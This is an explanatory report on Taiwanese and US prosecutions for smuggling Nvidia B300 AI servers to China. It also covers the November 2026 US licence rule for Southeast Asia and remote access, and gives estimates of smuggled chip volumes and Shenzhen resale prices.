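On 24 July investigators searched the home and office of a senior manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch, surnamed Chang. 三立新聞網 reported that they suspected Chang of working with Wang of Super Micro to issue false documents. The court again ordered detention incommunicado. 台灣大紀元 called this the third wave of searches. It brought the number of people in detention to seven.

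Nvidia approves individual orders for machines with its most powerful chips, so a manager at its Taiwan branch could help or block a sale even when Nvidia was not formally the seller.

### How the customer checks were meant to work

Prosecutors describe a system in which Nvidia and Super Micro both check the buyer. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) and a second report by the Central News Agency, 王 (2026), in *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*, give these steps:

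1. The buyer must be on Nvidia's whitelist, a register of approved customers.
2. The buyer submits documents that name the end user and the end use, and both companies verify them.
3. The buyer may not resell the servers.
4. For a large order, sales staff and technicians from both companies inspect the site and confirm the intended use.
5. Nvidia approves the order, and Super Micro then agrees to the sale.

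Focus Taiwan reports that orders of more than eight servers required a site visit. The wording in the Chinese report would normally also include an order of exactly eight, but an order for 130 required a visit either way.

Site visits matter because a data centre is much harder to fake than a form. A B300 server with eight chips draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so 130 of them need about 1.8 megawatts, excluding cooling. A technician can ask to see the power supply and check whether it can meet that demand. The visit could also show whether the space is available and whether the customer has a plausible use for more than a thousand of Nvidia's most powerful chips.

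### How the order passed the checks

Two men surnamed Chen ran Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server seller. One was its president. Prosecutors say the other, who was still on the run when they filed charges, actually controlled the company. In February 2025 the two allegedly set out to resell AI servers at a profit, after getting their company onto Nvidia's whitelist by means prosecutors have not disclosed.

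They also controlled a company in Japan, which 王 describes as a cut-out, a firm placed between the seller and the final buyer to hide the link between them. According to ABC News, prosecutors say some of the defendants set up this company, and allege that some created fake websites and falsified information to get around the export restrictions.

In July 2025, with a prospective customer, the group planned the export. It told Nvidia and Super Micro that the servers would run in rented space at a Chief Telecom data centre in Taiwan. 三立新聞網 reports that the lease was fictitious. A domestic end user suited the plan because a sale to a Taiwanese company without a Chinese parent normally needs no US licence.

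But Chief Telecom's site had too little electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers. Prosecutors say the defendants knew this and hid it. Chang then emailed senior people at Nvidia to say the required checks were complete and ask them to approve the order. Super Micro agreed to sell all 130 machines to Flying Tiger.

If this account is right, the fourth check failed because Nvidia's decision-makers relied on one manager's report and did not see the site themselves. Nvidia could have asked for photographs, meter readings or written confirmation from the data centre's management, but a Chief Telecom employee is also a defendant and might have supplied false answers.

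The payments could also have exposed the plan. Prosecutors accuse Chang of concealing that Flying Tiger could not afford the servers and that Chinese companies paid for them. Finance staff who asked how a small dealer could pay for 130 AI servers could have become suspicious without visiting a data centre.

Prosecutors call the companies' controls "rigorous" and say that the defendants were "fully aware" of them. Stricter checks make the deception look more deliberate, which helps the prosecutors' case, so their description is weaker evidence that the checks were good.

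### Three deliveries

Flying Tiger received the servers in stages. Prosecutors divide the order into three transactions, which drew in more participants.

The first was for only two servers. The original buyer could not pay, so Lu of Albatron allegedly referred Flying Tiger to a buyer in China.

The second order was for 64 servers. Another man surnamed Wang, head of the trading company Long Wins, heard about the servers from Super Micro's Wang and gave Lu the details of another Chinese buyer. Super Micro's Wang then hinted to Lin, the colleague who had handled the order, that he knew where the servers were going. Lin allegedly agreed to share the proceeds with him to avoid exposure. The two Chens gave Super Micro's Taiwan branch a false statement to obtain the servers.

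These 66 servers went to Chinese buyers in three batches. Fifty travelled through Indonesia, and the remaining 16 went directly to China.

The third transaction was for another 64 servers. Eight went to Japan, then to Hong Kong and on to the mainland. The other 56 were also meant for a company in Japan, but the authorities seized them before they left Taiwan.

| Route | Servers | Share of the 74 that arrived | Share of the 130 ordered | Chips, at eight per server |
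|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through Indonesia | 50 | 67.6% | 38.5% | 400 |
| Directly to China | 16 | 21.6% | 12.3% | 128 |
| Through Japan and Hong Kong | 8 | 10.8% | 6.2% | 64 |
| All that reached China | 74 | 100% | 56.9% | 592 |
| Stopped in Taiwan | 56 | – | 43.1% | 448 |
| Whole order | 130 | – | 100% | 1,040 |

The chip counts are based on the usual eight B300s per server, so the 74 servers delivered would contain 592 chips.

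Reports also differ on how many servers the authorities seized. Bloomberg reported "around 50" in early July, while all the main reports of the indictment give 56. The first number was probably an estimate from early in the investigation. It does not refer to the 50 servers sent through Indonesia, which had already left Taiwan.

More than a fifth of the servers that reached China were shipped directly from Taiwan. The group's main false story, about a data centre in Taiwan, was meant to deceive Nvidia and Super Micro. It served to get the machines to Flying Tiger, but the dealers still had to get them through customs. The wire reports do not give the contents of the export declarations for the 16 direct shipments.

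The 43% of servers that the authorities stopped should not be read as a detection rate, because all 56 were in the last transaction, after 74 others had passed through Taiwanese ports or airports. If the case really began with a drug inquiry, it is also weak evidence of how often customs officers recognise a controlled server on their own.

### What the defendants allegedly earned

Prosecutors put the illicit gains from the 74 servers at US$21,205,531 (about NT$675 million) and attribute them to the Chen who is still at large. That is roughly US$287,000 per server, or about US$36,000 per chip. A B300 server costs considerably more than US$287,000, so the figure seems to be the gain on the resale rather than the total Chinese buyers paid.

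A man surnamed Ho, a friend of Lin and the head of Quintai Electronics, allegedly issued four false invoices to Lu to conceal the flow of illicit proceeds. A smaller sum, about NT$39.16 million of Albatron's assets, left the company through these invoices. Prosecutors treat this as a related case with separate charges.

### Who the defendants are

| Firm | Defendant | Alleged part |
|---|---|---|
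| Nvidia, Taiwan office | Chang, manager | Reported to Nvidia that the checks were complete; hid the buyer's lack of funds and the Chinese source of payment |
| Super Micro, Taiwan branch | Lin, sales manager | Handled the order; agreed to share the proceeds with Wang |
| Super Micro, Taiwan branch | Wang, sales manager | Told the head of Long Wins about the servers; took a share of the proceeds |
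| Albatron Technology, distributor | Lu, chief executive | Put Flying Tiger in touch with a Chinese buyer; accepted false invoices |
| Chief Telecom, data centre operator | Tsai, project manager | Helped to conceal that the site could not run 130 servers |
| Flying Tiger Technology, server dealer | Chen, president | Planned the resale; gave Super Micro a false statement |
| Long Wins, trading company | Wang, head | Found a second Chinese buyer |
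| Chance See International, customs clearance | Yu, head | No separate act in the wire reports |
| Quintai Electronics | Ho, head | Issued the false invoices; not accused of smuggling |

For Tsai, the part in the table is an inference from an allegation that prosecutors make against the defendants as a group.

The three men whom the court detained in May were probably Chen, Yu and Wang of Long Wins. Neither the Taiwanese wire reports nor the prosecutors' first announcement identifies them, but the other four people in custody were Chang, Lin, Wang of Super Micro and the Albatron executive, which leaves only three defendants in the smuggling case besides Tsai.

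Some headlines report eight defendants and others nine. The Central News Agency counted the eight people whom prosecutors charged over the servers. The Taipei Times and the Associated Press also counted Ho, whose charge concerns only Albatron's money. The second Chen would be a tenth, but prosecutors had not indicted him by 24 August.

### The charges and the sentences sought

Prosecutors charged the first eight people in the table with breach of trust and forgery. They charged Lin, Lu and Ho with aggravated breach of trust under the Securities and Exchange Act, which protects the shareholders of listed companies, so Lin and Lu face both sets of charges. The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026) calls the aggravated charge embezzlement.

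The forgery charge covers the false end-user documents. Breach of trust is a less obvious charge in a smuggling case. Under Taiwan's Criminal Code, it applies to someone who manages another person's affairs, violates that duty for gain or to do harm, and causes a loss. Chang owed this duty to Nvidia, and Lin and Wang owed it to Super Micro, so prosecutors are treating the two American companies as victims of their own employees. The dealers and the customs broker had no such duty, so they presumably face the charge as accomplices.

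The defence may dispute the alleged loss, since Nvidia and Super Micro presumably received the normal price for their products. According to the Taipei Times, prosecutors argue that the defendants raised companies' compliance costs and severely damaged Taiwan's international image. Higher compliance costs can be a loss to an employer, but damage to the country's image is harder to fit into an offence that protects the person whose affairs the defendant managed.

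Prosecutors asked for the statutory maximum of five years in prison for Chang and three others. The Associated Press and the Central News Agency both report four defendants, but The Korea Times reports that prosecutors sought up to five years for seven, which may reflect the maximum penalty that the charges carry. Prosecutors called Chang the key figure in the release of the servers and complained of evasive answers and a poor attitude. They asked the court to be lenient with Ho and Lu, who confessed to everything and cooperated.

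Five years is also the maximum sentence for an unlicensed export to a restricted area under Article 27 of the Foreign Trade Act. If the planned controls had been in force in 2025, prosecutors could not have sought a longer sentence for each offence. But some of the evidence would have mattered less, because the court would not have to decide, for example, whether Nvidia suffered a loss. It is less clear whether Article 27 would have covered the 56 seized servers, since nobody completed their export.

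The heaviest penalty in the case is for aggravated breach of trust under the Securities and Exchange Act, an offense unrelated to China. It carries three to ten years in prison when the loss is NT$5 million or more, and Albatron's alleged loss is nearly eight times that.

### How much weight the indictment can bear

A Taiwanese prosecutor must bring charges once there is enough evidence to suspect the accused of a crime, but a court needs more than that to convict. The indictment is therefore good evidence of what investigators believe after three months of searches and questioning, though the defendants have not yet had the chance to challenge it in court.

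The evidence is stronger for some parts of the case than for others. The 56 servers are physical evidence and are still in Taiwan. Lu's confession supports the account of how Flying Tiger found buyers, although a defendant who hopes for a lighter sentence has a reason to agree with prosecutors. It is less clear what Chang knew. An accomplice could have sent the email that wrongly reported a finished check, but so could a careless manager who trusted what Super Micro's staff had said. Prosecutors will need other evidence, such as messages or payments, to rule out carelessness.

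The case also reveals almost nothing about the Chinese end of the trade. The wire reports do not name any of the buyers, so it is unclear from them whether the servers went to a large technology company, a reseller or a state institution. The indictment describes only one network and is not evidence of how many others there were.

### Since August

In response to the charges, Nvidia spokesperson Patrick Rutherford said the company would work with the Taiwanese authorities "to help them resolve the allegations as quickly as possible". Super Micro said the arrests of its two former employees had resulted from its own cooperation with investigators, and promised to keep improving its export compliance programme.

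On 16 November 三立新聞網 covered foreign press reports that Nvidia had privately asked Taiwanese officials for help and expressed concern about the case. The Keelung prosecutors' office said it knew nothing about this. Such an approach would be somewhat at odds with the prosecutors' view of Nvidia as a victim, though not necessarily improper, since companies often speak to governments about employees in custody.

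There seems to have been no verdict by early December, and no reports of a trial have appeared. The confessions of Ho and Lu are the nearest thing to a plea. *美超微捲25億美元AI晶片走私案！關聯承包商認罪* (彭, 2026) reports a guilty plea on 8 October, but in a separate American case over Super Micro servers. The two cases are easy to confuse because each has a defendant who is a Taiwan-based manager surnamed Chang. The Chang in the American case worked for Super Micro, according to Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), while the one in the Keelung case worked for Nvidia.

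## Cases outside Taiwan and the US licence rule of November 2026

In March 2026, two months before the first detentions in Keelung, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people over a much larger trade in Super Micro servers. As in the Keelung case, the prosecutors allege a false end user and help from inside Super Micro's Taiwan office. But many of these servers came from American factories and only passed through Taiwan on the way to Southeast Asia. In November the US government began requiring a licence for AI chips and servers bound for four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil.

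### The Super Micro case in New York

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member who ran business development; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The department does not name the manufacturer. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* reports that Super Micro has acknowledged the indictment and pointed out that the company is not a defendant.

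Prosecutors describe the scheme in these steps:

1. Liaw and Chang told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use.
2. The defendants and Company-1 produced false records that named it as the end user, so that Super Micro would approve the order.
3. Super Micro shipped the servers, often from American assembly lines, to its own facilities in Taiwan and then on to Company-1.
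4. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. That is the value of its purchases, though press reports often give it as the value of the smuggled goods. The department says how much went to China in only one stated period, late April to mid-May 2025, when the total was at least $510 million. At an assumed $350,000 per eight-chip server, that would be about 1,450 servers, some 20 times the 74 that reached China in the Keelung case.

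The department does not say which Southeast Asian country Company-1 was in, or how many of the servers passed through Taiwan. A transfer between two Super Micro sites would probably not have looked suspicious to a customs officer. The onward shipment would need a permit under the planned Taiwanese controls if the ministry applies them to goods that only pass through the island. A manager who knew the servers were bound for China could then face prison, because the High Court ruled in the GigaIPC case that a false destination is no defence.

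Chang, a Taiwanese citizen, was a fugitive when the department announced the charges. Taiwan and the United States have no extradition treaty. If Chang is in Taiwan, prosecutors there could not apply the new law to the alleged conduct in 2024 and 2025, and would have to charge an offence that already existed in Taiwanese law at the time.

### Replica servers and a guilty plea

Super Micro's compliance staff audited Company-1's purchases in August 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants had already sent the real servers to China and replaced them with thousands of non-working replicas. The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing for that inspection by using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial numbers.

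Replica servers draw no power, so an inspector who asked to see them running would have discovered they were fake. But the inspectors were in a warehouse, where nobody expects servers to be switched on. The storage was a warning sign, because AI chips lose value quickly and a genuine data-centre company has little reason to leave thousands of them in boxes.

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October, as Freifeld reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The indictment had charged each defendant with three conspiracies: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the government. The export-control charge carries up to 20 years in prison, four times the maximum under Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act. Patel reported in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) that Sun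 admitted all three charges and a fourth, obstruction of justice.

Liaw denies the charges, as Constantin noted in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Patel reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after the defence disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. A subpoena demands evidence and does not make the company a suspect. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but a jury will have to decide from other evidence what Liaw knew.

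### Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand

Megaspeed, a data-centre business that buys from Nvidia, is the best-known Singapore company in this dispute. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gives the background.

House Democrats then asked for records of a Singapore investigation into diverted chips, and lawmakers are examining whether US officials mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Their complaint is about the officials' conduct and is not evidence that Megaspeed diverted anything. Both Super Micro cases rest on detailed indictments, while there is much less public evidence on Megaspeed.

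A data-centre company can also give Chinese customers access without smuggling, by installing its servers where it said it would and letting a customer in Shenzhen use them over the internet.

In Malaysia the main question has been who owns the buyer. BIS confirmed in May that Chinese-owned companies need a licence everywhere. The issue, Quartz (2026) reported, was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had been able to get high-end processors. A subsidiary can buy openly in its own name, without forged papers, if the seller believes that the sale requires no licence.

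The Thai case is closer to ordinary smuggling. US prosecutors have charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to buy millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand. MCAC's announcement, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, describes the chips as "sought". Prosecutors do not have to prove that any chips arrived, because the charge is conspiracy.

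### Nvidia's denials and Huang's testimony

Patel says Nvidia usually responds to such cases by saying that it follows the export rules and cannot see what happens to its hardware after it leaves authorised channels. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang testified that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said that Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

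Both of Huang's statements can be true, since a supplier can obey the law and still have its products smuggled. The argument about visibility fits the New York case better than the Keelung one. In the New York case, Super Micro sold the servers to Company-1, and they disappeared afterwards. In the Keelung case, Nvidia approved the order before the sale, allegedly on the basis of a false report from one of its managers.

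### What the November rule covers

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. It is an "interim final rule", which binds exporters immediately although the agency accepts comments for another 60 days. Following an executive order, the rule uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but it still covers AI chips above the performance thresholds and the computers that contain them.

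The Huang scandal probably affected the date of the rule more than its content. Dille called the rule the first policy response to the scandal in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026), but the four days between the resignation and the filing were too few to draft a rule of this length. The law firm Wiley described the rule as "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

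| Subject | What now needs a US licence | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Five countries | AI chips and servers sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Buyers with a US headquarters or parent, if the exporter files reports |
| Rented computing power | AI chips and servers for data centres that give Chinese-owned companies large amounts of computing power | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media |
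| Chip design | Advanced logic chips for designers in the five countries, unless the designer has US approval | None for designers without approval |

The commerce secretary can add countries to the first group. BIS also warns that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with measures such as import restrictions or a lower standing in the US export control system. Taiwan is not among the five countries, but the warning gives its government another reason to show that it prosecutes smugglers.

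### The five countries and the Keelung routes

The foreign direct product rule still applies worldwide, so the new licence requirement covers servers shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to Southeast Asia. A server brand in Taipei that sells ten B300 servers to a hosting company in Penang must now apply for a US licence first, even if the order form is accurate. Before 19 November, the brand needed a licence only if the buyer had a Chinese parent or the brand knew that the servers were going on to China.

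Such a licence could have made the New York scheme much harder if Company-1 was in one of the listed countries, because US officials could have examined the buyer before the first server left, instead of inspecting a warehouse after the servers had gone.

The US licence rule would have done less in the Keelung case. The dealers sent 50 servers through Indonesia, but they had told Nvidia and Super Micro that all 130 would stay in Taiwan. Neither company would have seen a reason to apply for a licence, and the dealers were not going to apply for one. The last chance to stop those 50 servers was at a Taiwanese port or airport, where officers enforce Taiwanese law. Another 64 servers went to Japan or were meant to go there, and Japan is not on the American list.

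### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an AI server could rent one abroad. BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. US controls therefore applied to the delivery of a server but not to its remote use.

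The new rule does not treat renting as an export either. It attaches the licence to the hardware. An exporter needs one if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips involved, to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. For Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, the limit works out as follows:

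12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each

A B300 scores more than twice as high, so fewer than 50 B300 servers would exceed the limit. The 74 servers that reached China in the Keelung case would be well above it. Before the rule, a Chinese developer might have got the same computing power from a data centre in Malaysia without smuggling servers.

Data-centre operators now have to find out who owns their customers, including indirect owners, and track the computing power they supply. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres operating as one count together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between them. It also notes that the control applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. A developer that rents less than the limit from each of several unconnected operators seems to remain outside the rule,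 although training one large model across separate sites is slow and difficult.

BIS reviews these applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial for direct sales of B300s to China. Operators that already supplied Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Some reports, including Inquisitr's, mistook this deadline for the date the whole rule takes effect. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements of this kind contestable, so some operators may argue that they never needed permission.

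### Chips made in Taiwan for designers abroad

A company can also get AI chips without Nvidia by designing its own and paying a foundry such as TSMC to make them. BIS already presumes that a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a finer one, is an AI chip for data centres, and the foundry needs a licence unless it can rebut that presumption. 전자신문's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026), from a South Korean technology newspaper, explains the three ways to do so:

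- the designer has US approval or authorisation;
- the foundry verifies the chip itself;
- an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer transistors than a set limit, normally 30 billion.

The November rule makes US approval the only option for chip designers in the five countries, and for those that are based or have a parent company in China, Russia or another country of concern. According to 전자신문, the change aims to stop Chinese owners from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia to order chips just under the transistor limit from Korean and Taiwanese foundries.

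The rule therefore covers chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a designer in Singapore or Penang. TSMC has to treat an advanced chip from an unapproved designer there as a controlled AI chip, even if it is meant for something else, though the rule does not forbid such chips. This will affect small design firms most, because they were the main users of the other two routes.

### Nvidia stops shipments to Southeast Asia

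A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Partners such as Dell and Super Micro told buyers in the four countries that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026).

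Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) links the halt to the new controls. The reports do not make clear whether Nvidia stopped only orders that lacked a licence, as the law required, or went further than the rule by also stopping servers for American companies' data centres in the region. Brazil is under the same licence requirement but was not included in the reported halt, which suggests that Nvidia was responding to more than the list of countries.

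The Straits Times wrote on 26 November that it was unclear whether the halt would be temporary. It is still unclear whether the halt has ended.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Route | Go-between | How the sale was made to look lawful | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keelung | Taiwan to China, directly or through Indonesia or Japan | Taiwanese server dealer | A fictitious lease at a Taiwanese data centre | Nine people charged |
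| New York | United States, Taiwan, Southeast Asia, China | A buyer in Southeast Asia | False end-user records, then replicas for inspectors | One guilty plea, one denial, one fugitive |
| Thailand | United States to China through Thailand, as planned | Three individuals | No detail in the announcement | Three people charged |
| Megaspeed | No diversion proved | Data-centre company in Singapore | No false papers proved | Under investigation |

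In both the Keelung and New York cases, someone got the servers out by presenting a buyer in a permitted place as the end user, and people inside Super Micro allegedly helped the order through the company's checks. The accused insiders were more senior in New York (a co-founder and a general manager) than in Keelung (sales managers).

Company-1 and Flying Tiger gave different false locations for their servers. Company-1 claimed to be an end user in Southeast Asia, the region US officials have focused on. Flying Tiger claimed that its servers would stay in Taiwan. This second method may be less common, but the five-country rule does not cover it, so it could become more attractive now that exports to Southeast Asia need a licence.

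Both cases also undermine the idea that a site visit settles the matter, because insiders can misreport the visit or stage the site.

### What detection leaves out

The cases investigators uncover are a poor sample of smuggling schemes, because some schemes are much easier to find than others. Suppose that 50 of 100 schemes rely on company insiders. If investigators find one in five of those, because insiders leave emails and quarrel over money, but only one in 50 of the rest, they will uncover ten schemes with insiders and one without. Anyone who generalized from these 11 cases would conclude that 91% of schemes involve insiders, when the true figure is 50%.

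The numbers are invented, but the known cases may well be skewed in this way. Both of the detailed ones involve Super Micro, perhaps because smugglers prefer its servers, or perhaps because investigators looked harder at the company after finding one scheme there. Japan and Indonesia appear in the evidence only because Taiwanese prosecutors traced servers to them, and a country whose police do not look for AI servers will have no known cases.

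Small orders are probably the largest gap. Nvidia's staff visit the site only when a client wants more than eight servers, so a dealer could avoid inspection by buying six at a time through several companies. The dealer would not need a fictitious data centre, a bribed manager or a warehouse of replicas, and would leave much less of the kind of evidence that the Keelung and New York prosecutors relied on.

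## Estimates of volume and price: how large the trade is and what might deter it

Investigators find only part of the smuggling, so every estimate of its total size depends on a guess about the rest. The research group Epoch AI estimates that about 280,000 restricted chips were smuggled into China in 2025, with a range of 110,000 to 751,000. The 74 Keelung servers would account for about one in 470 of those chips. The trade has become far more profitable since the Keelung dealers planned their order. By October 2026, sellers in Shenzhen were asking more than four times the factory price for a B300 server.

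### How many chips reach China

In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, published an early estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). Its analysts used known cases to estimate the number of sellers in China and the volume each handled, then multiplied the two. At the median, smuggled chips provided about a tenth of the AI training computing power China acquired that year. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later used this estimate to project a figure for 2025.

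Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two calculations. The first starts with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an older AI chip. Epoch AI counts a chip of the B300's generation as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. It reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undiscovered smuggling, assuming that about 25% of diverted computing power is discovered. Nobody has measured that rate, so Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This calculation's median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

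The second calculation follows the CNAS method. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed 20 to 200 sellers, most of them selling about 200 to 12,000 chips each a year, and added a margin for chips that bypass dealers. Its median for 2024 and 2025 together is 700,000. Blending the two calculations gives 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

| Estimate | Year | Chips, central figure | 90% range |
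|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Zakaria | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000 to 388,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |

The figures agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI also took much of its model of the sellers from CNAS.

Epoch AI's list of allegations also depends heavily on two cases, which make up 89% of the total. Company-1, the buyer in the New York indictment, accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000. The public evidence for both figures is incomplete, so Epoch AI's simulations let Megaspeed's contribution fall as low as zero.

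Individually documented shipments add up to much less. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million in total through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips as part of larger contracts, for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. C4ADS counted only chips that documents named explicitly, so its total is roughly a lower bound.

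An estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China make up roughly a third of the country's AI computing power and about 3% of the world's. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That description is defensible for the world market, but not for China's.

### The Keelung servers in proportion

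The 592 chips in the Keelung group's deliveries amount to these shares of Epoch AI's central figures for 2025:

592 ÷ 280,000 chips ≈ 0.21%

592 × 2.5 ÷ 480,000 H100-equivalents ≈ 0.31%

This comparison is rough because some of the deliveries may have taken place in early 2026. Supplying the 2025 total would take about 470 networks of this size, or a few very large ones and many small ones. Taiwan's share is unknown. According to Stan, the economy ministry said on 6 December that several cases of servers diverted through third countries were already under judicial investigation, but it gave no details.

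### What customs data can and cannot reveal

Taiwanese trade figures first drew attention to Malaysia in spring 2025. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached about $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives $2.4 billion for March 2025, perhaps because it covers different product codes. It also reports $6.45 billion of GPU shipments in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024.

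Such a rise could reflect diversion, because Malaysia had few data centres able to use that many servers two years earlier, but Malaysia's construction boom would explain it equally well. Buyers also had a reason to stock up before the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect in May 2025. Taiwanese export records show only the first destination. Gigabyte, for example, says that a server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was one it had shipped to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026).

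Comparing two countries' records of the same trade gives better evidence. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have a reason to lie to Malaysian customs, which has required permits for American AI chips since 2025. They have much less reason to lie to Chinese customs, because China does not enforce American controls. Dealers told the Chinese magazine *Caijing* that they declared servers at the mainland border and haggled over who would pay the 13% import tax.

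The $3.2 billion gap still has other possible explanations. If a server goes from Malaysia to Hong Kong and later to Shenzhen, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia, even if every form is accurate. The category also includes servers without AI chips. If the whole gap were smuggled AI servers, at an assumed $350,000 each, it would amount to about 9,100 servers, or 73,000 chips, about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for the two years.

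Shippers can also keep servers out of the figures for server exports by describing them falsely. In June 2026 Malaysian officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers that had been declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that servers in an October case were declared as electric components.

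These comparisons all concern Malaysia, whereas the Keelung group used Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong. A monthly total for Japan would probably not reveal smuggling on that scale, since the eight servers that travelled through Japan cost about $4.4 million at the factory price. *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Taiwan's exports came to $574.3 billion from January to August 2026 and that data-processing machines made up 33.5% of them, or about $24 billion a month. Hong Kong's figures are also hard to interpret, because so much lawful trade passes through it to the mainland.

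### What a B300 server costs and what it fetches

The most detailed prices come from *倒卖B300*, a *Caijing* investigation that the financial news site 华尔街见闻 republished. It gives a factory price of about $550,000 for a B300 server and a series of quotes from dealers in Shenzhen. The dollar figures below use the article's exchange rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar. The November quote comes from Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

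| Date in 2026 | Quote for one server | In dollars | Multiple of factory price |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 5.5 to 7 million yuan, in stock | $0.82 to 1.04 million | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| Early August | Delivery in 8 to 12 weeks | $1.35 million | 2.5 |
| 8 September | 10.3 million yuan, delivery in 4 to 8 weeks | $1.54 million | 2.8 |
| September | Over 15 million yuan, in stock | $2.24 million | 4.1 |
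| 10 October | Over 17 million yuan, in stock | $2.53 million | 4.6 |
| Late November | Highest price | $3.4 million | 6.2 |

These are asking prices, and many of the people quoting them had no server to sell. One broker went to a Shenzhen hotel where the owner of some B300s was supposedly staying and found 40 or 50 brokers outside. After two months, he had arranged no sales.

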